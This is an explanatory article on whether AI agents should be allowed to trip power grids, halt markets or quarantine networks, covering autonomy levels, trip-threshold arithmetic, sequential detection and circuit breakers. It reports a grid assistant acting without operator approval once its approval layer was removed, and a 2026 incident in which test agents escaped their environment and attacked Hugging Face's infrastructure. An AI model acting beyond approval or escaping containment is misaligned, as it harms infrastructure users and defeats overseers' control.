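# When an AI agent may trigger an emergency shutdown of shared infrastructure

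## What it means to let an AI agent shut down shared infrastructure

Power grids, stock exchanges and large computer networks all contain devices that can stop them, or cut off part of them, without waiting for a person. Almost all of these devices follow fixed rules and act when a measured value passes a set limit. AI agents, which are programs built around AI models that can take actions as well as answer questions, could instead assess the whole situation before stopping anything. Deciding whether an agent should ever have that power, over which parts of a system and with what checks, draws on power engineering, market regulation, computer security and AI safety.

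The usual reason for leaving people out of a shutdown decision is speed. On 28 April 2025 the power grid of Spain and Portugal collapsed faster than its operators could respond. At 12:32:57 a transformer near Granada disconnected because the voltage was too high, cutting off 355 megawatts of generation. Nineteen seconds later another 727 megawatts disconnected near Badajoz, followed by 928 megawatts across several provinces. By 12:33:21, 24 seconds after the first disconnection, every alternating-current line linking Spain to France and Morocco had opened. These times come from the *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026) by ENTSO-E, the association of Europe's grid operators. POWER Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout* reports that more than 50 million people lost electricity.

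The operators had shunt reactors, coils that hold voltage down by absorbing reactive power, the part of an alternating current's power that surges back and forth without doing work. In Spain, staff had to connect them by hand. About 58% of their capacity was in use at 12:32, and staff could not connect the rest in time. Automatic load shedding, which cuts off some customers so that the others keep their supply, acted in time but did not help. Engineers had designed it mainly for a shortage of generation, which makes frequency fall, whereas this collapse started with rising voltage.

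A grid is *shared infrastructure*, meaning a system that many parties depend on and none can leave immediately. A *trip* is an automatic action that stops or disconnects part or all of such a system. The Granada transformer tripped, followed by the solar and wind plants.

Some of those were *needless trips*, meaning trips when there was no emergency, or when stopping did more harm than continuing. POWER Magazine reports that investigators found some plants that disconnected too early because their overvoltage limits were set below the required level, and others that tripped instantly instead of waiting for a brief spike to pass. Each disconnection reduced the absorption of reactive power, which raised the voltage for the remaining plants and set off the next trip. A trip like that protects the owner's expensive equipment, but it made things worse for everyone else on the grid. Whether a trip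 was needless therefore depends on whose harm one counts, and for shared infrastructure that has to include harm to everyone connected.

The opposite error is a *missed trip*, a failure to stop when stopping would have prevented greater harm. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) gives an example. In February 2026 a man fell at the bottom of an escalator in a station in Somerville, Massachusetts, and his shirt tightened around his throat. Riders passed for more than twenty minutes, and none pressed the marked stop button. He died ten days later. Pressing the button without cause can also do harm, since a sudden stop can injure people standing on the steps.

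A *safe state* is the condition a system should be left in after a stop. An escalator is usually safe when it is stopped, but a power grid that is off can do serious harm. Parts of Spain went without power for as long as 16 hours, and several attempts to restart regions from their own power stations failed. A safe state for a grid would be a smaller grid that still runs. The EU's AI Act requires that high-risk AI systems can come to a halt "in a safe state", but Perez points out that it does not specify what counts as one.

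### Fixed rules and learned judgement

An overvoltage trip opens a breaker if the voltage stays above a limit for longer than a set delay. Engineers can test the device at every voltage it might meet and can later say with certainty whether it worked as intended. But it cannot take account of anything besides the voltage and how long it lasts. In April 2025, each plant's protection acted on the voltage at its own connection, and no device measured the combined effect of the disconnections.

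An AI agent could in principle monitor the state of the whole system. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines agents as compound software systems that contain one or more AI models, operate in an environment and take actions in it. For a grid, the inputs might include voltages at hundreds of points, generation schedules, the position of every switch and the operators' log. Voltages that day had been growing more variable since about 9:00. Between 12:03 and 12:22 the grid went through two bouts of oscillation, and the steps that operators took to calm them raised the voltage. An agent that recognised this pattern might have had ten minutes or more to respond.

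That is conjecture, and it supports agents less than it first seems to. The useful action would have been to connect reactors, which is not a trip. The investigators recommended controlling the reactors automatically, which a fixed rule can do. So although the blackout is strong evidence that people are sometimes too slow, it is rather weak evidence that an agent was needed. Engineers can usually write a rule for a failure once they understand it, so the case for learned judgement has to rest on emergencies that nobody has written a rule for yet.

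The drawback is that nobody can list an agent's behaviour in advance. A test can cover the full range of inputs to a relay, the device that applies a rule like the one above, but not the inputs to an agent that reads logs, alarms and messages. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) reports a test in which eight language models judged whether code contained security flaws. Their answers varied from run to run. Trivial renaming flipped GPT-4's answer in roughly one case in six, and adding unrelated library functions flipped it in one case in four. GPT-4 dates from 2023 and current models are far more capable, so the rates are out of date. The type of error is still worth knowing about, because a relay's output does not change when someone renames the substation.

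An intruder can also manipulate the data from which software learns what normal behaviour looks like. When a control system exposed to this risk behaves oddly, Ghanem would have the software alert a person and leave the decision to them.

### Four levels of authority

An AI agent can have different degrees of authority to shut down a system, and much of the argument about human oversight comes from people having different degrees in mind. Distinguishing four degrees is enough for most purposes.

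| Level | What the agent does | What happens if no person responds |
|---|---|---|
| Recommends | Proposes a trip; a person carries it out | No trip |
| Acts after approval | Prepares the trip and carries it out once a person agrees | No trip |
| Acts unless vetoed | Announces the trip, waits a set time, then carries it out | The trip goes ahead |
| Acts alone | Trips at once and informs people afterwards | The trip has already happened |

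Published scales divide autonomy into slightly different levels. Ghanem's includes bounded autonomy, in which a machine can take reversible actions on its own if an accountable person has authorised them beforehand, while a supervisor can veto or halt it in real time. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) goes straight from acting after approval to acting alone within bounds, then adds a level for agents that pass some of their authority to other agents. Neither scale has a separate level for the *veto window*, the set time in which a person can cancel an announced action. It deserves one because the action goes ahead if nobody responds, whereas an agent that needs approval would not act.

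Which level can work depends on how the time left before the harm becomes unavoidable (*w*) compares with the time a competent person needs to review the case (*r*). If *w* is shorter than *r*, there is too little time for approval, which for Ghanem leaves either bounded autonomy or not automating the action. In Spain, *w* was at most 24 seconds once the large trips had begun.

The same limit applies to a veto window of length *v*. The window is a real check only if *v* is at least *r*, and the shutdown comes in time only if *v* is less than *w*, so both conditions can hold only when *r* is less than *w*. If an emergency leaves 24 seconds to act but takes two minutes to understand, any veto window short enough for the shutdown to come in time will close before a person can judge whether to veto it, so the agent is in effect acting alone.

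When *r* is less than *w*, a person could have approved the trip, but the veto window still helps because the trip goes ahead if nobody responds, as on the escalator. The drawback is that a needless trip also goes ahead when the operator is busy or out of the room.

Acting alone is easier to defend when a person can undo the result quickly, and Ghanem treats reversibility as the most important criterion. For example, a machine needs a person's approval to isolate a computer in live use unless automatic restoration exists and someone has tested it. Disconnecting a region of a power grid would probably not meet this condition, given how many of the Spanish restarts failed.

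An agent's authority doesn't have to increase with its capability. Feng and colleagues argue that autonomy is a separate design decision, since even a very capable agent has little autonomy if it must consult its user before every step. They also distinguish autonomy from the range of actions an agent's tools allow. For example, an agent that can open a single local breaker on a grid without asking has more autonomy than one that needs approval to black out a province, even though its actions affect a much smaller area. Assessing the risk of either agent requires considering both its autonomy and the actions available to it.

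Something also has to enforce the level. *A Governance-Aware Large Language Model Orchestrated Agentic Digital Twin* (2026) describes an assistant for a grid control room, which its developers tested on a digital twin (a working simulation) of the Greek transmission network. A layer of software outside the language model allowed only listed tools to run and held back every action with side effects until an operator approved it. When the developers removed the layer, the same model acted without approval in all 45 runs that required it. This result follows partly from the design, since removing the layer also removed the step where the model had to wait for approval. But it does show that the approval step enforced the limit on the model's authority, and that the model did not enforce that limit itself when the step was gone.

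### Two meanings of "kill switch"

Most public discussion of kill switches in 2026 has been about people stopping AI systems. The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill introduced in the US Congress in July, would require developers of advanced AI to keep the ability to throttle, suspend or shut down their products. Hall reported in *What even is an AI kill switch?* that the bill was still in committee in mid-September. In *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025) describe what halting AI development itself would require, such as tracking the location of AI chips and monitoring data centres.

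Letting an AI agent shut down infrastructure, for example by tripping a power line, is a separate question from letting people shut down the AI. People worried about losing control of AI systems want them to be easy to switch off, but this can conflict with protecting the grid. If the grid relies on an agent for protection, switching the agent off is like removing a relay and leaves the grid unprotected until something replaces it. An agent with authority to trip the grid is also something else attackers could take over, so people need a way to revoke that authority quickly.

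In July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents got out of their test environment during an internal test of cyber capabilities, and some 700 of them joined an attack on the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to OpenAI's account, which Perez cites, Hugging Face's "security team and agents detected and stopped the activity". They did so without knowing where it came from. The quoted wording doesn't show how much the defending AI agents did on their own authority.

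Perez objects to the switch metaphor because it makes stopping look like a hardware problem, when the difficult questions are who may stop what, on what evidence, and whose knowledge counts. Perez is writing about stopping AI systems, but the objection applies at least as well to AI systems that stop other things. In trading, *kill switch* has a narrower and more useful meaning. It is a means of stopping one participant or program at once, for instance by cancelling all of a firm's orders.

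### What agents do in late 2026

The AI in regular use on power grids mostly does forecasting and planning, which don't involve disconnecting equipment. *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI* (Wilden, 2026) reports that utilities use it to predict demand and to decide which equipment to maintain first. PJM, a large US grid operator, and the utility Duke Energy use it to speed up parts of the process for connecting new power plants, according to Canary Media's *These AI tools could help get clean power onto the grid faster*.

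Tools for the control room are at an earlier stage, and the ones on offer recommend actions to operators. California's grid operator has piloted a system with AI agents for managing outages (Latitude Media, *Under the hood of CAISO's AI outage management pilot*). EPRI (2026), a research institute for the power industry, has opened for testing an assistant that sorts alarms and answers operators' questions about them. Amazon Web Services (2026) has proposed an agent as "co-operator", with the human "in the lead" for decisions. *AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden* (Larson, 2026) reports that the US Department of Energy is paying for more tools to support operators in real time. Verdantix's *Market Insight* finds that autonomous real-time control remains limited because of security, regulation and operational risk.

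Record-keeping is another obstacle. One expert told Wilden that most utilities could not reconstruct what an AI system had read, what it did and why. A utility that can't do this could not tell afterward whether a shutdown was needed, which makes even the "acts after approval" level hard to supervise.

Automation has gone further in computer network security, where AI already does much of the work of detecting intrusions, sorting alerts and classifying malicious software, as Ghanem describes. In the final of a 2025 competition run by the US defence research agency DARPA, which allowed no human involvement, AI systems found 54 of 63 planted software flaws and produced accepted repairs for 68% of those they found. Finding and repairing flaws is different from cutting off a live system. But some attacks move faster than anyone can approve a response, and Ghanem would let a machine quarantine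 a computer that is already sending out stolen data without waiting for human approval.

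## Weighing a needless shutdown against a missed one

A machine that can quarantine a computer without approval will sometimes cut off a healthy one. Whether that is acceptable depends on how often it happens and how much harm the quarantine prevents when the intrusion is real. The same is true of tripping a power line or halting an exchange, and decision theory has a simple rule for all three. Let *p* be the probability that the emergency is real, *L* the net harm that a stop would avert if it is, and *C* the harm that a needless stop would cause.

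If the system keeps running, the expected loss is *pL*. If it stops, the expected loss is (1 − *p*)*C*, since the stop is needless only when there is no emergency. Stopping is better when *pL* > (1 − *p*)*C*, which rearranges to

*p* > *C* / (*C* + *L*)

The right-hand side is the *trip threshold*, the lowest probability of an emergency that justifies a stop. Suppose a stop would avert $1 billion of harm in an emergency and a needless one would cost $50 million. The threshold is then 50/1,050, or about 4.8%. Stopping is justified even when the odds are almost 20 to 1 against an emergency, because failing to stop in an emergency costs 20 times as much as stopping needlessly.

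The low threshold depends heavily on *C*. Suppose the person who estimated *C* counted lost sales but forgot about hospitals, and a needless stop actually costs $200 million. The threshold should then have been 16.7%, and an agent that still uses 4.8% will shut the system down in many cases where stopping does more harm than good on average. The table shows the effect of underestimating *C* when *L* is $1 billion and *p* is 9%.

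| True cost of a needless stop | Correct trip threshold | Average gain from stopping when *p* is 9% |
|---|---|---|
| $50 million | 4.8% | $44.5 million |
| $100 million | 9.1% | −$1 million |
| $200 million | 16.7% | −$92 million |
| $500 million | 33.3% | −$365 million |

The same formula appears in other fields. *When Should AI Decide, Defer, and Deviate?* (2026) uses it to decide whether a donated kidney should stay in the standard order of offers. Wrongly keeping a kidney in the order is treated as twice as bad as wrongly taking it out, so the threshold for keeping it is two thirds. *Removable Defects* (2026) calls such a threshold "an economic quantity, not an engineering constant", which has to change when the stakes do. Blacking out a city does more harm in a heatwave than on a mild night. An agent could recalculate its threshold every hour, which is an advantage over a fixed setting,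 but a bad estimate of *C* could then change what the agent does.

The rule also assumes that *p* is calibrated: emergencies occur in 5% of the cases to which the agent assigns 5%. In *The Intervention Paradox*, Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model to predict when an AI agent was about to fail at a task. Even after a standard correction, its stated probabilities differed from the actual frequencies by 13 to 15 percentage points on average. Larger models may do better, but an error of that size would make a threshold of 4.8% meaningless.

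### Why most alarms are false

Suppose an emergency is under way in 1 of every 10,000 intervals, and a detector catches 99% of emergencies and gives a false alarm in 0.1% of normal intervals. A million intervals will contain 100 emergencies, of which the detector catches 99. The other 999,900 intervals produce about 1,000 false alarms. So about 9% of the alarms are real, or 99 of roughly 1,099.

With the original figures, the 9% chance that an alarm is real is well above the 4.8% threshold, so the agent should still shut the system down on every alarm, even though ten out of eleven are false. But if a needless stop costs $100 million, the threshold rises to 9.1%, and the same alarm falls just short of it.

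People tend to overlook how much an event's rarity affects the share of alarms that are real, a mistake known as the base-rate fallacy. Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, considered a small computer installation that logs a million records a day, about 20 of which come from intrusions. Even a detector that caught every intrusion would need a false-alarm rate of about 1 in 100,000 for two thirds of its alarms to be real. At a rate of 1 in 1,000, about 2% would be real. Axelsson expected security staff to learn to ignore such a system. Veto windows have the same problem, because a person who has seen fifty false alarms may cancel the next shutdown without checking whether the alarm is real. If the agent acts alone, every false alarm causes a needless shutdown.

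Frequent checking makes false alarms a much bigger problem. An agent that checks once a second makes 86,400 checks a day, so a false-alarm rate of 0.1% means about 86 false alarms a day. A faulty sensor tends to stay faulty, so these would probably come in clusters and cause fewer separate shutdowns. Real emergencies are far rarer. If there is one a year, only about 1 alarm in 32,000 is real.

For an alarm to reach the 4.8% threshold in that case, the false-alarm rate has to fall to about 1 in 1.6 million checks. That still allows 20 needless trips a year, which together do as much harm as missing the one real emergency would. This is only the break-even point, and few people would accept a grid that went dark every two or three weeks for no reason. A false-alarm rate per check can sound excellent and still be too high to be useful, so it is better to specify needless trips per year. Requiring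 several detectors to agree can reduce needless trips, provided the detectors don't all fail together.

A detector may also give more false alarms in use than it was set to give. Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues (2026), in *RESCUE*, studied monitors that watch a simulated robot arm and reset it when a task seems to be failing. They calculated the false alarm rate above which unnecessary resets would take more time than the monitor saved. Even for a detector that recognised every failure at once, the limit was only 2.0% to 3.3%. For one real monitor, it was 1% or less. Its designers had set that monitor to give 5%, and it gave about 7% on new runs. Another monitor, also set for 5%, gave 26.5%.

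These rates were acceptable for the robot because a failed run only wasted some time, but they don't carry over to power grids, where a missed emergency does far more harm relative to a needless stop. The drift from 5% to 26.5% is more worrying, because the threshold formula doesn't protect against a detector that behaves differently in service than it did during tuning.

### Waiting for more evidence

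Besides carrying on or stopping the infrastructure, the agent can wait and gather more evidence. Pauker and Kassirer (1980), in *The threshold approach to clinical decision making*, worked out the medical version, in which a doctor can withhold treatment, treat at once or order a test. Testing makes sense only when the probability of disease is between two thresholds. Below the lower one, the disease is too unlikely for the test to be worthwhile, and above the upper one, the doctor should treat without testing.

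The value of waiting depends on how fast the damage grows. Suppose *p* = 10%, with *L* = $1 billion and *C* = $50 million as before. Stopping now has an expected loss of $45 million, against $100 million for carrying on. Suppose also that one more minute would settle the question for certain, but that in a real emergency the damage would grow by *g* during that minute. Waiting then has an expected loss of 0.1*g*, so it is better than stopping if *g* is less than $450 million. At *p* = 50% the limit falls to $50 million, so an agent that strongly suspects an emergency should be much less willing to wait. The true limits are lower still, because evidence rarely settles a question completely.

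Waiting before a shutdown can work, as wildfire prevention in California shows. In dry, windy weather, the state's electric utilities turn off power lines that might otherwise start fires, a measure they call a public safety power shutoff. People make these decisions, but the trade-off is the same as for an agent. According to Southern California Edison's *Public Safety Power Shutoff Post-Event Report for October 8, 2025 De-Energization Event* (2025), the company warned 42,939 customers based on forecasts, then waited for live wind readings and cut off 1,215 of them, fewer than 3%. It could wait because the weather developed over days.

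Waiting is sometimes riskier. In the robot simulations, Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues restarted failing runs from saved points to find the last moment at which the robot had a reasonable chance of success. Most failing runs of one robot model had no such moment if the robot simply carried on. In the runs that did, every monitor they tested raised its alarm too late more than half the time. Alarms at random moments were usually late too, so the monitors' late alarms reflect how early the chance disappeared as much as the quality of the monitors.

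### Sequential testing

An agent that waits needs a way to add up weak evidence as it arrives. The standard method is CUSUM, short for "cumulative sum". *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (Xie, Zou and colleagues, 2021) describes it and related methods. CUSUM scores each new reading by the logarithm of how many times more likely that reading would be in an emergency than in normal operation. It adds the scores to a running total, resets the total to zero whenever it would go negative, and raises an alarm when the total reaches a limit.

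Suppose a sensor reads either high or low once a second. In normal operation 10% of readings are high, and in an emergency 50% are. A high reading is five times as likely in an emergency, so it scores the natural logarithm of 5, about +1.6. A low reading scores the logarithm of 0.5/0.9, about −0.6. Setting the limit at the logarithm of 1,000, about 6.9, allows at most one false alarm per 1,000 readings on average. Here is one possible run, in which the emergency starts at reading 6.

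| Reading | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor | low | high | low | low | low | high | high | low | high | high | high |
| Total | 0 | 1.6 | 1.0 | 0.4 | 0 | 1.6 | 3.2 | 2.6 | 4.2 | 5.8 | 7.4 |

The stray high reading at 2 fades within three seconds. The low reading at 8 delays the alarm but doesn't cancel the earlier evidence, and the total passes the limit at reading 11. A rule that used only the latest reading would have tripped either at reading 2 or not at all.

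When false alarms are rare, the average delay is roughly the limit divided by the average score per reading during an emergency. Here that score is about 0.51, so the average delay is about 14 readings, and the run in the table had a shorter delay than most. Allowing only one false alarm per million readings raises the limit to 13.8 and the average delay to about 27 readings. Making false alarms a thousand times rarer therefore only doubles the delay, which is why accumulating evidence is so much better than reacting to single readings.

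The agent that checks every second may still be too slow. It needed a false-alarm rate of 1 in 1.6 million to break even, and with this sensor that means an average delay of about 28 seconds, while the Spanish collapse took only 24. To react faster at the same false-alarm rate, the agent would need more readings per second or a sensor that separates emergencies from normal operation more sharply. More readings help less than it seems, because two readings a tenth of a second apart contain mostly the same information.

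Shiryaev's related method fits the threshold formula more directly because it updates *p* itself after every reading, starting from an assumed chance that an emergency begins in any given second. If that chance is 1 in 10,000, four high readings in a row from the same sensor raise *p* from zero to 0.05%, 0.3%, 1.5% and then about 7%, which is above the 4.8% threshold. Shiryaev proved that stopping once *p* passes a fixed level gives the shortest average delay for a given probability of a false alarm. The best level may be higher than *C*/(*C* + *L*), because that formula is for an agent that must decide now, and an agent that has time for another reading should sometimes take it.

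### Smaller stops, and stops that do harm

The agent should often compare a full stop with a partial one, not only with carrying on. Suppose it could disconnect one district, which would cost $5 million if needless and avert $700 million of the $1 billion loss. This smaller stop is better than carrying on once *p* passes 0.7%, and the full stop is better than the smaller one only once *p* passes 13%. So at *p* = 9%, the agent should disconnect the district, whereas under the original formula it would have stopped everything.

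*Balancing Wildfire Risk and Power Outages through Optimized Power Shut-Offs* (Rhodes, Ntaimo and Roald, 2020) compared two ways of shutting off power on a model grid with 8,550 megawatts of demand. One was a program that chose which components to turn off, and the other was a simple rule that turned off the whole high-risk region. The program cut the wildfire risk by more than half while leaving only 10 megawatts of demand unserved. In a more cautious setting, it disconnected less than half as much demand as the regional rule and left less than a third of the risk. It did this by keeping some risky lines on because they carried a lot of power.

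But the program removed most of the grid's spare routes, so one more fault could cause a serious outage. A shutdown can therefore create a new hazard while removing the old one. *Security Constrained Optimal Power Shutoff* (2023) adds a limit on how much demand the grid could lose after such a fault. When the limit allowed some loss, the fire risk stayed about as low as before and the grid was more reliable.

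This is why *L* has to be the net harm averted. If an emergency would do $1.05 billion of damage and stopping costs $50 million whether or not the emergency is real, *L* is $1 billion. If stopping actually costs $200 million, *C* rises, *L* falls to $850 million, and the threshold becomes 19%. A stop that does more damage than the emergency is never worthwhile, however certain the agent is.

A stop may also fail to help. Vasudev and colleagues let their failure predictor interrupt AI agents, either by undoing the last action or by adding a warning. Given a failing run and a successful one, the predictor rated the failing one as more likely to fail 94% of the time. Yet the interruptions cut one model's success rate on a set of research questions from 64% to 38%, because they disrupted runs that would have succeeded. Vasudev and colleagues derive a condition similar to the threshold formula.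 Interrupting helps only if the share of tasks that would fail anyway exceeds *d*/(*r* + *d*), where *d* is the share of otherwise successful runs that an interruption causes to fail and *r* is the share of otherwise failing runs that it causes to succeed. For simulated household tasks, *d* was about 56% and *r* about 12%, giving a threshold of 82%. The agent failed 89% of those tasks, and interrupting it helped a little.

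### Whose losses count

An engineer can't set *C* by measurement alone, because somebody has to decide whose losses go into it. In late 2019, California's three large investor-owned utilities shut off power to more than 2.1 million customer accounts to prevent wildfires, Utility Dive reports. A power line had started the 2018 Camp Fire, which killed 84 people, and wildfires had driven PG&E, one of the three utilities, into bankruptcy. Most of the harm from a shutoff, by contrast, fell on customers.

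The state's regulator, the California Public Utilities Commission, had required utilities to weigh both kinds of harm since 2012. In June 2021, it announced that all three had broken its guidelines (CPUC, 2021). The utilities maintained that they had considered public safety, but the commission found that they had largely failed to identify, let alone weigh, the risks of cutting power, including those to schoolchildren and to people who depend on medical equipment. It concluded that this may have led to more shutoffs than necessary. In terms of the formula, the utilities had left out most of *C*, which makes the threshold too low.

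*Optimal Load Shedding for Public Safety Power Shutoffs* (2023) describes the cost of shutting off power too early as lost revenue. That covers only the utility's share of the harm, although the paper's method does give priority to important customers. The regulator stopped utilities from recovering the income they lost during shutoffs until they showed that they were weighing public harm properly. This gives utilities a reason to hesitate, but the price of a day's electricity is tiny compared with the harm to someone whose ventilator stops. The regulator has no power to award damages for injuries, lost wages or business losses.

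Weighing a needless shutdown against a missed one involves political choices that better measurement can't settle. Rhodes and colleagues let the operator give hospitals more weight than other customers, but in their tests they gave every megawatt the same weight. Counting losses in dollars would instead favour a busy office district over a poor neighbourhood. The operator can't avoid these choices by shutting off power less often, since people in the path of a fire had no more say than people in a blackout. Any single figure for *C* given to an agent therefore reflects somebody's choices. If the agent's owner sets the figure, it will probably be too low whenever the owner would bear the losses from a missed trip and others would bear those from a needless one.

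### When nobody can estimate the costs

One objection is that nobody knows *L* or *C* for an event that has never happened, so the formula only makes guesses look precise. Rhodes and colleagues accept much of this, calling the costs of fires and blackouts "notoriously difficult" to estimate. They calculated the best shutoff for each of a hundred weightings and left the choice to the operator.

The formula needs only the ratio of the two costs, which is less information than the objection suggests. *A Machine-learning based Probabilistic Perspective on Dynamic Security Assessment* (2019) makes this point about alarms on power grids. Any threshold implies a ratio, even if nobody wrote it down. An operator who won't estimate the cost of a blackout but sets the threshold at 20% has treated a missed shutdown as four times as bad as a needless one.

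Rough ranges are often enough as well. If *C* is between $50 million and $500 million and *L* is between $500 million and $2 billion, the threshold is between 2.4% and 50%. Wherever the true costs fall within those ranges, an agent with a reliable *p* of 60% should trigger the shutdown and one with a *p* of 1% should not. People only need to debate cases where *p* is between 2.4% and 50%.

These replies are fairly convincing about *L* and *C*, but less so about *p*. When a hazard recurs, people can compare predictions with outcomes. After the first large shutoff of 2019, PG&E found at least 100 places where wind had damaged lines that would otherwise have been live. PG&E's *Public Safety Power Shutoff Post-Event Report for July 15, 2026* (2026) describes a shutoff that affected 5,186 customers, after which inspectors found no damage or hazards. One such result doesn't show that the decision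 was wrong, because with a threshold of 5%, most correct decisions to stop will turn out to be needless. Over many shutoffs, though, inspections would show whether the predicted risks were about right.

An unprecedented emergency has no record of past cases. Some of the methods that Xie and colleagues review can detect a change without an advance description of the emergency, for example by comparing recent data with data from normal operation. But they show only that something has changed, and a public holiday or a new factory can also change the data without justifying a shutdown.

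This is a problem for the case for AI agents, which rests on emergencies that no written rule covers, because *p* is hardest to check in those emergencies. The formula is most useful here when a small, quickly reversible stop is available. If a needless stop costs $5 million instead of $50 million, it has to avert only $100 million of harm to have the same 4.8% threshold, so acting can be justified even if the agent makes large errors.

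## Trading halts and kill switches in financial markets

A pause in trading is one of the least disruptive ways to stop shared infrastructure. Nobody loses heat or light, and trading can usually start again within minutes. US exchanges have had fixed rules for halting the whole stock market since 1988. But traders know the rules and can see a halt coming, so they may change what they do before it starts, for example by hurrying to sell, whereas the current in a power line doesn't rise because a relay is about to open.

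A *trading halt* is a pause in trading that an exchange imposes, and a *market circuit breaker* is a rule that imposes one automatically.

### How a halt starts and ends

The US market-wide circuit breaker compares the S&P 500, an index of 500 large US companies, with its close the previous day. NYSE's *Market-Wide Circuit Breakers FAQ* (2024) lists the breaker's three levels.

| Fall in the S&P 500 | Before 3:25 p.m. | From 3:25 p.m. |
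|---|---|---|
| 7% | Trading halts for at least 15 minutes | No halt |
| 13% | Trading halts for at least 15 minutes | No halt |
| 20% | Trading ends for the day | Trading ends for the day |

If the index closed at 6,000 yesterday, today's halt levels are 5,580, 5,220 and 4,800. The two shorter halts can each happen only once a day, and both count from yesterday's close. If the market reopens after a 7% halt and loses another 5%, it is down about 11.7% and trading continues. The New York Stock Exchange holds no reopening auctions after 3:50 p.m., so a halt that began much later than 3:25 could run into the closing auction at 4:00.

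The *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021), which US exchanges wrote with advice from large trading firms, explains how a market-wide halt works. Before the market opens, a central processor that combines price data from all the exchanges calculates the three index levels that trigger a halt. From 9:30 a.m., it receives a new index value every second. When the value passes one of these levels, the processor sends a message, and each stock's home exchange then orders a halt in that stock. In March 2020, this process halted trading in more than 9,000 securities.

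Trading in S&P 500 futures, which are contracts to trade the index at a set price on a later date, took longer to stop. Staff at CME in Chicago, where the futures trade, learned of each halt on a conference call and stopped trading by hand about a minute later. About 4,400 contracts were traded during those delays.

Trading resumes through an auction. Traders can enter and cancel orders during the halt, and the home exchange then looks for a single price at which buyers and sellers can trade. At NYSE Arca, an electronic exchange, that price must fall within set limits. If it doesn't, the exchange widens the limits and tries again five minutes later. At the New York Stock Exchange, a market maker (a firm that stands ready to buy and sell) can run the auction by hand if it needs human judgement. Other exchanges wait for the home exchange to reopen the stock.

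The design of the auction seems to affect whether trading pauses again. The MWCB Working Group found that, after the halts of March 2020, exchange-traded products whose auctions did not use widening limits were more likely to hit another pause within half an hour than products whose auctions did. The two groups traded on different exchanges, so the limits may not explain the whole difference.

Individual stocks have a separate rule, which the law firm Sidley summarizes in *Market-Wide Circuit Breakers*. Each stock has a price band around its average price over the previous five minutes, extending 5% either way for most large companies. If the average is $100, nobody can trade the stock below $95 or above $105. When the lowest offer to sell falls to $95, the stock enters a "limit state". If it is still in that state 15 seconds later, its home exchange pauses trading for five minutes and then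 holds an auction.

These bands move with the average, so a sudden fall triggers a pause but a slow one doesn't. A stock that loses 1% a minute stays within about 4% of its five-minute average, and could lose a third of its value in 40 minutes without a pause. Under the market-wide rule, a 7% fall has the same effect whether it takes four minutes or four hours.

### What halts have done in practice

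In the Flash Crash of 6 May 2010, US share prices collapsed and recovered within minutes. The market-wide rule for halting trading then required a 10% fall in the Dow Jones average, which fell about 9%. Even a 10% fall would not have halted trading, because the worst of the crash came at about 2:45 p.m. and a fall of that size could not trigger a halt after 2:30.

A much smaller stop did take effect when CME's software paused trading in the main S&P 500 futures contract for five seconds. The software is designed to detect when one trade would set off automatic sell orders that would in turn set off more. Trading programs can place new orders within five seconds, though people have no time to think. US regulators reported later that year that selling pressure eased during the pause and that the price began to recover soon afterwards. This is a single episode, and buyers might have returned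 anyway. The pause also didn't stop many individual stocks from falling further, a few of them to one cent.

Regulators responded with rules for individual stocks, which were tested hardest on 24 August 2015. Staff at the SEC, the US securities regulator, counted 1,278 pauses in 471 securities that day, most of them in exchange-traded funds, which hold baskets of shares. Each pause followed the rule, but a fund is hard to price when some of the shares it holds aren't trading, so pauses in some securities made others harder to trade. Many securities reopened and then paused again. Circuit breakers in stock index futures also went off several times that morning, according to WatersTechnology's *Revisiting Circuit Breakers After Black Monday*. The S&P 500 never fell by as much as 6%, so no market-wide halt occurred. As in the Spanish blackout, nothing took account of the combined effect of many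 local stops.

China's market-wide circuit breaker lasted four trading days. From 1 January 2016, a 5% move in the CSI 300 index halted trading for 15 minutes, and a 7% move ended it for the day. According to *Intraday price jumps, market liquidity, and the magnet effect of circuit breakers*, by Jian, Zhu and colleagues, the index reached the 5% threshold at 1:12 p.m. on 4 January and the 7% threshold at 1:33, less than seven minutes after trading resumed. On 7 January it reached them at 9:42 and 9:58 a.m., so the market was open for only about a minute between the two halts. Regulators suspended the rule the next day, after the stock market had lost more than 10% of its value.

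The two levels were probably too close together, and the US had already made that mistake. Its market-wide rule halted trading for the first time on 27 October 1997, after prices fell 4.5%. Trading reopened half an hour later, prices fell to the second level, at about 7%, and the market closed for the day. According to the MWCB Working Group, the prevailing view afterwards was that the low, closely spaced levels may have added to the selling. US exchanges raised the first level to 10% in 1998, then lowered it to 7% after the Flash Crash, when prices fell by less than 10%. They chose each new setting in response to the last crisis, which is a poor way to find the right threshold but may be the only one available when halts are this rare.

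The present US rule has halted the market four times, all in March 2020, as the COVID-19 pandemic spread.

| Date | Time of halt | Lowest point that day | Close |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 March | 9:34:13 a.m. | −8.0% | −7.6% |
| 12 March | 9:35:44 a.m. | −9.6% | −9.5% |
| 16 March | 9:30:01 a.m. | −12.2% | −12.0% |
| 18 March | 12:56:17 p.m. | −9.8% | −5.2% |

The MWCB Working Group concluded that the halts worked as intended and seemed to calm the market without causing harm. All S&P 500 stocks were trading again within 15 minutes of each halt's end, and prices became less volatile after the reopening auctions. Some of that calming would have happened without a halt, since extreme volatility rarely lasts, but we can't know how much. The halt on 16 March is the hardest to defend because it came one second after the market opened, before most S&P 500 stocks had held the opening auctions that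 set their first prices.

A 20% market fall has never triggered a trading halt, so the evidence about such a halt comes from drills. While preparing for a drill in 2019, the exchanges discovered that they had different plans for reopening the next morning. They have since agreed on a common procedure.

### Do traders rush to sell before a halt?

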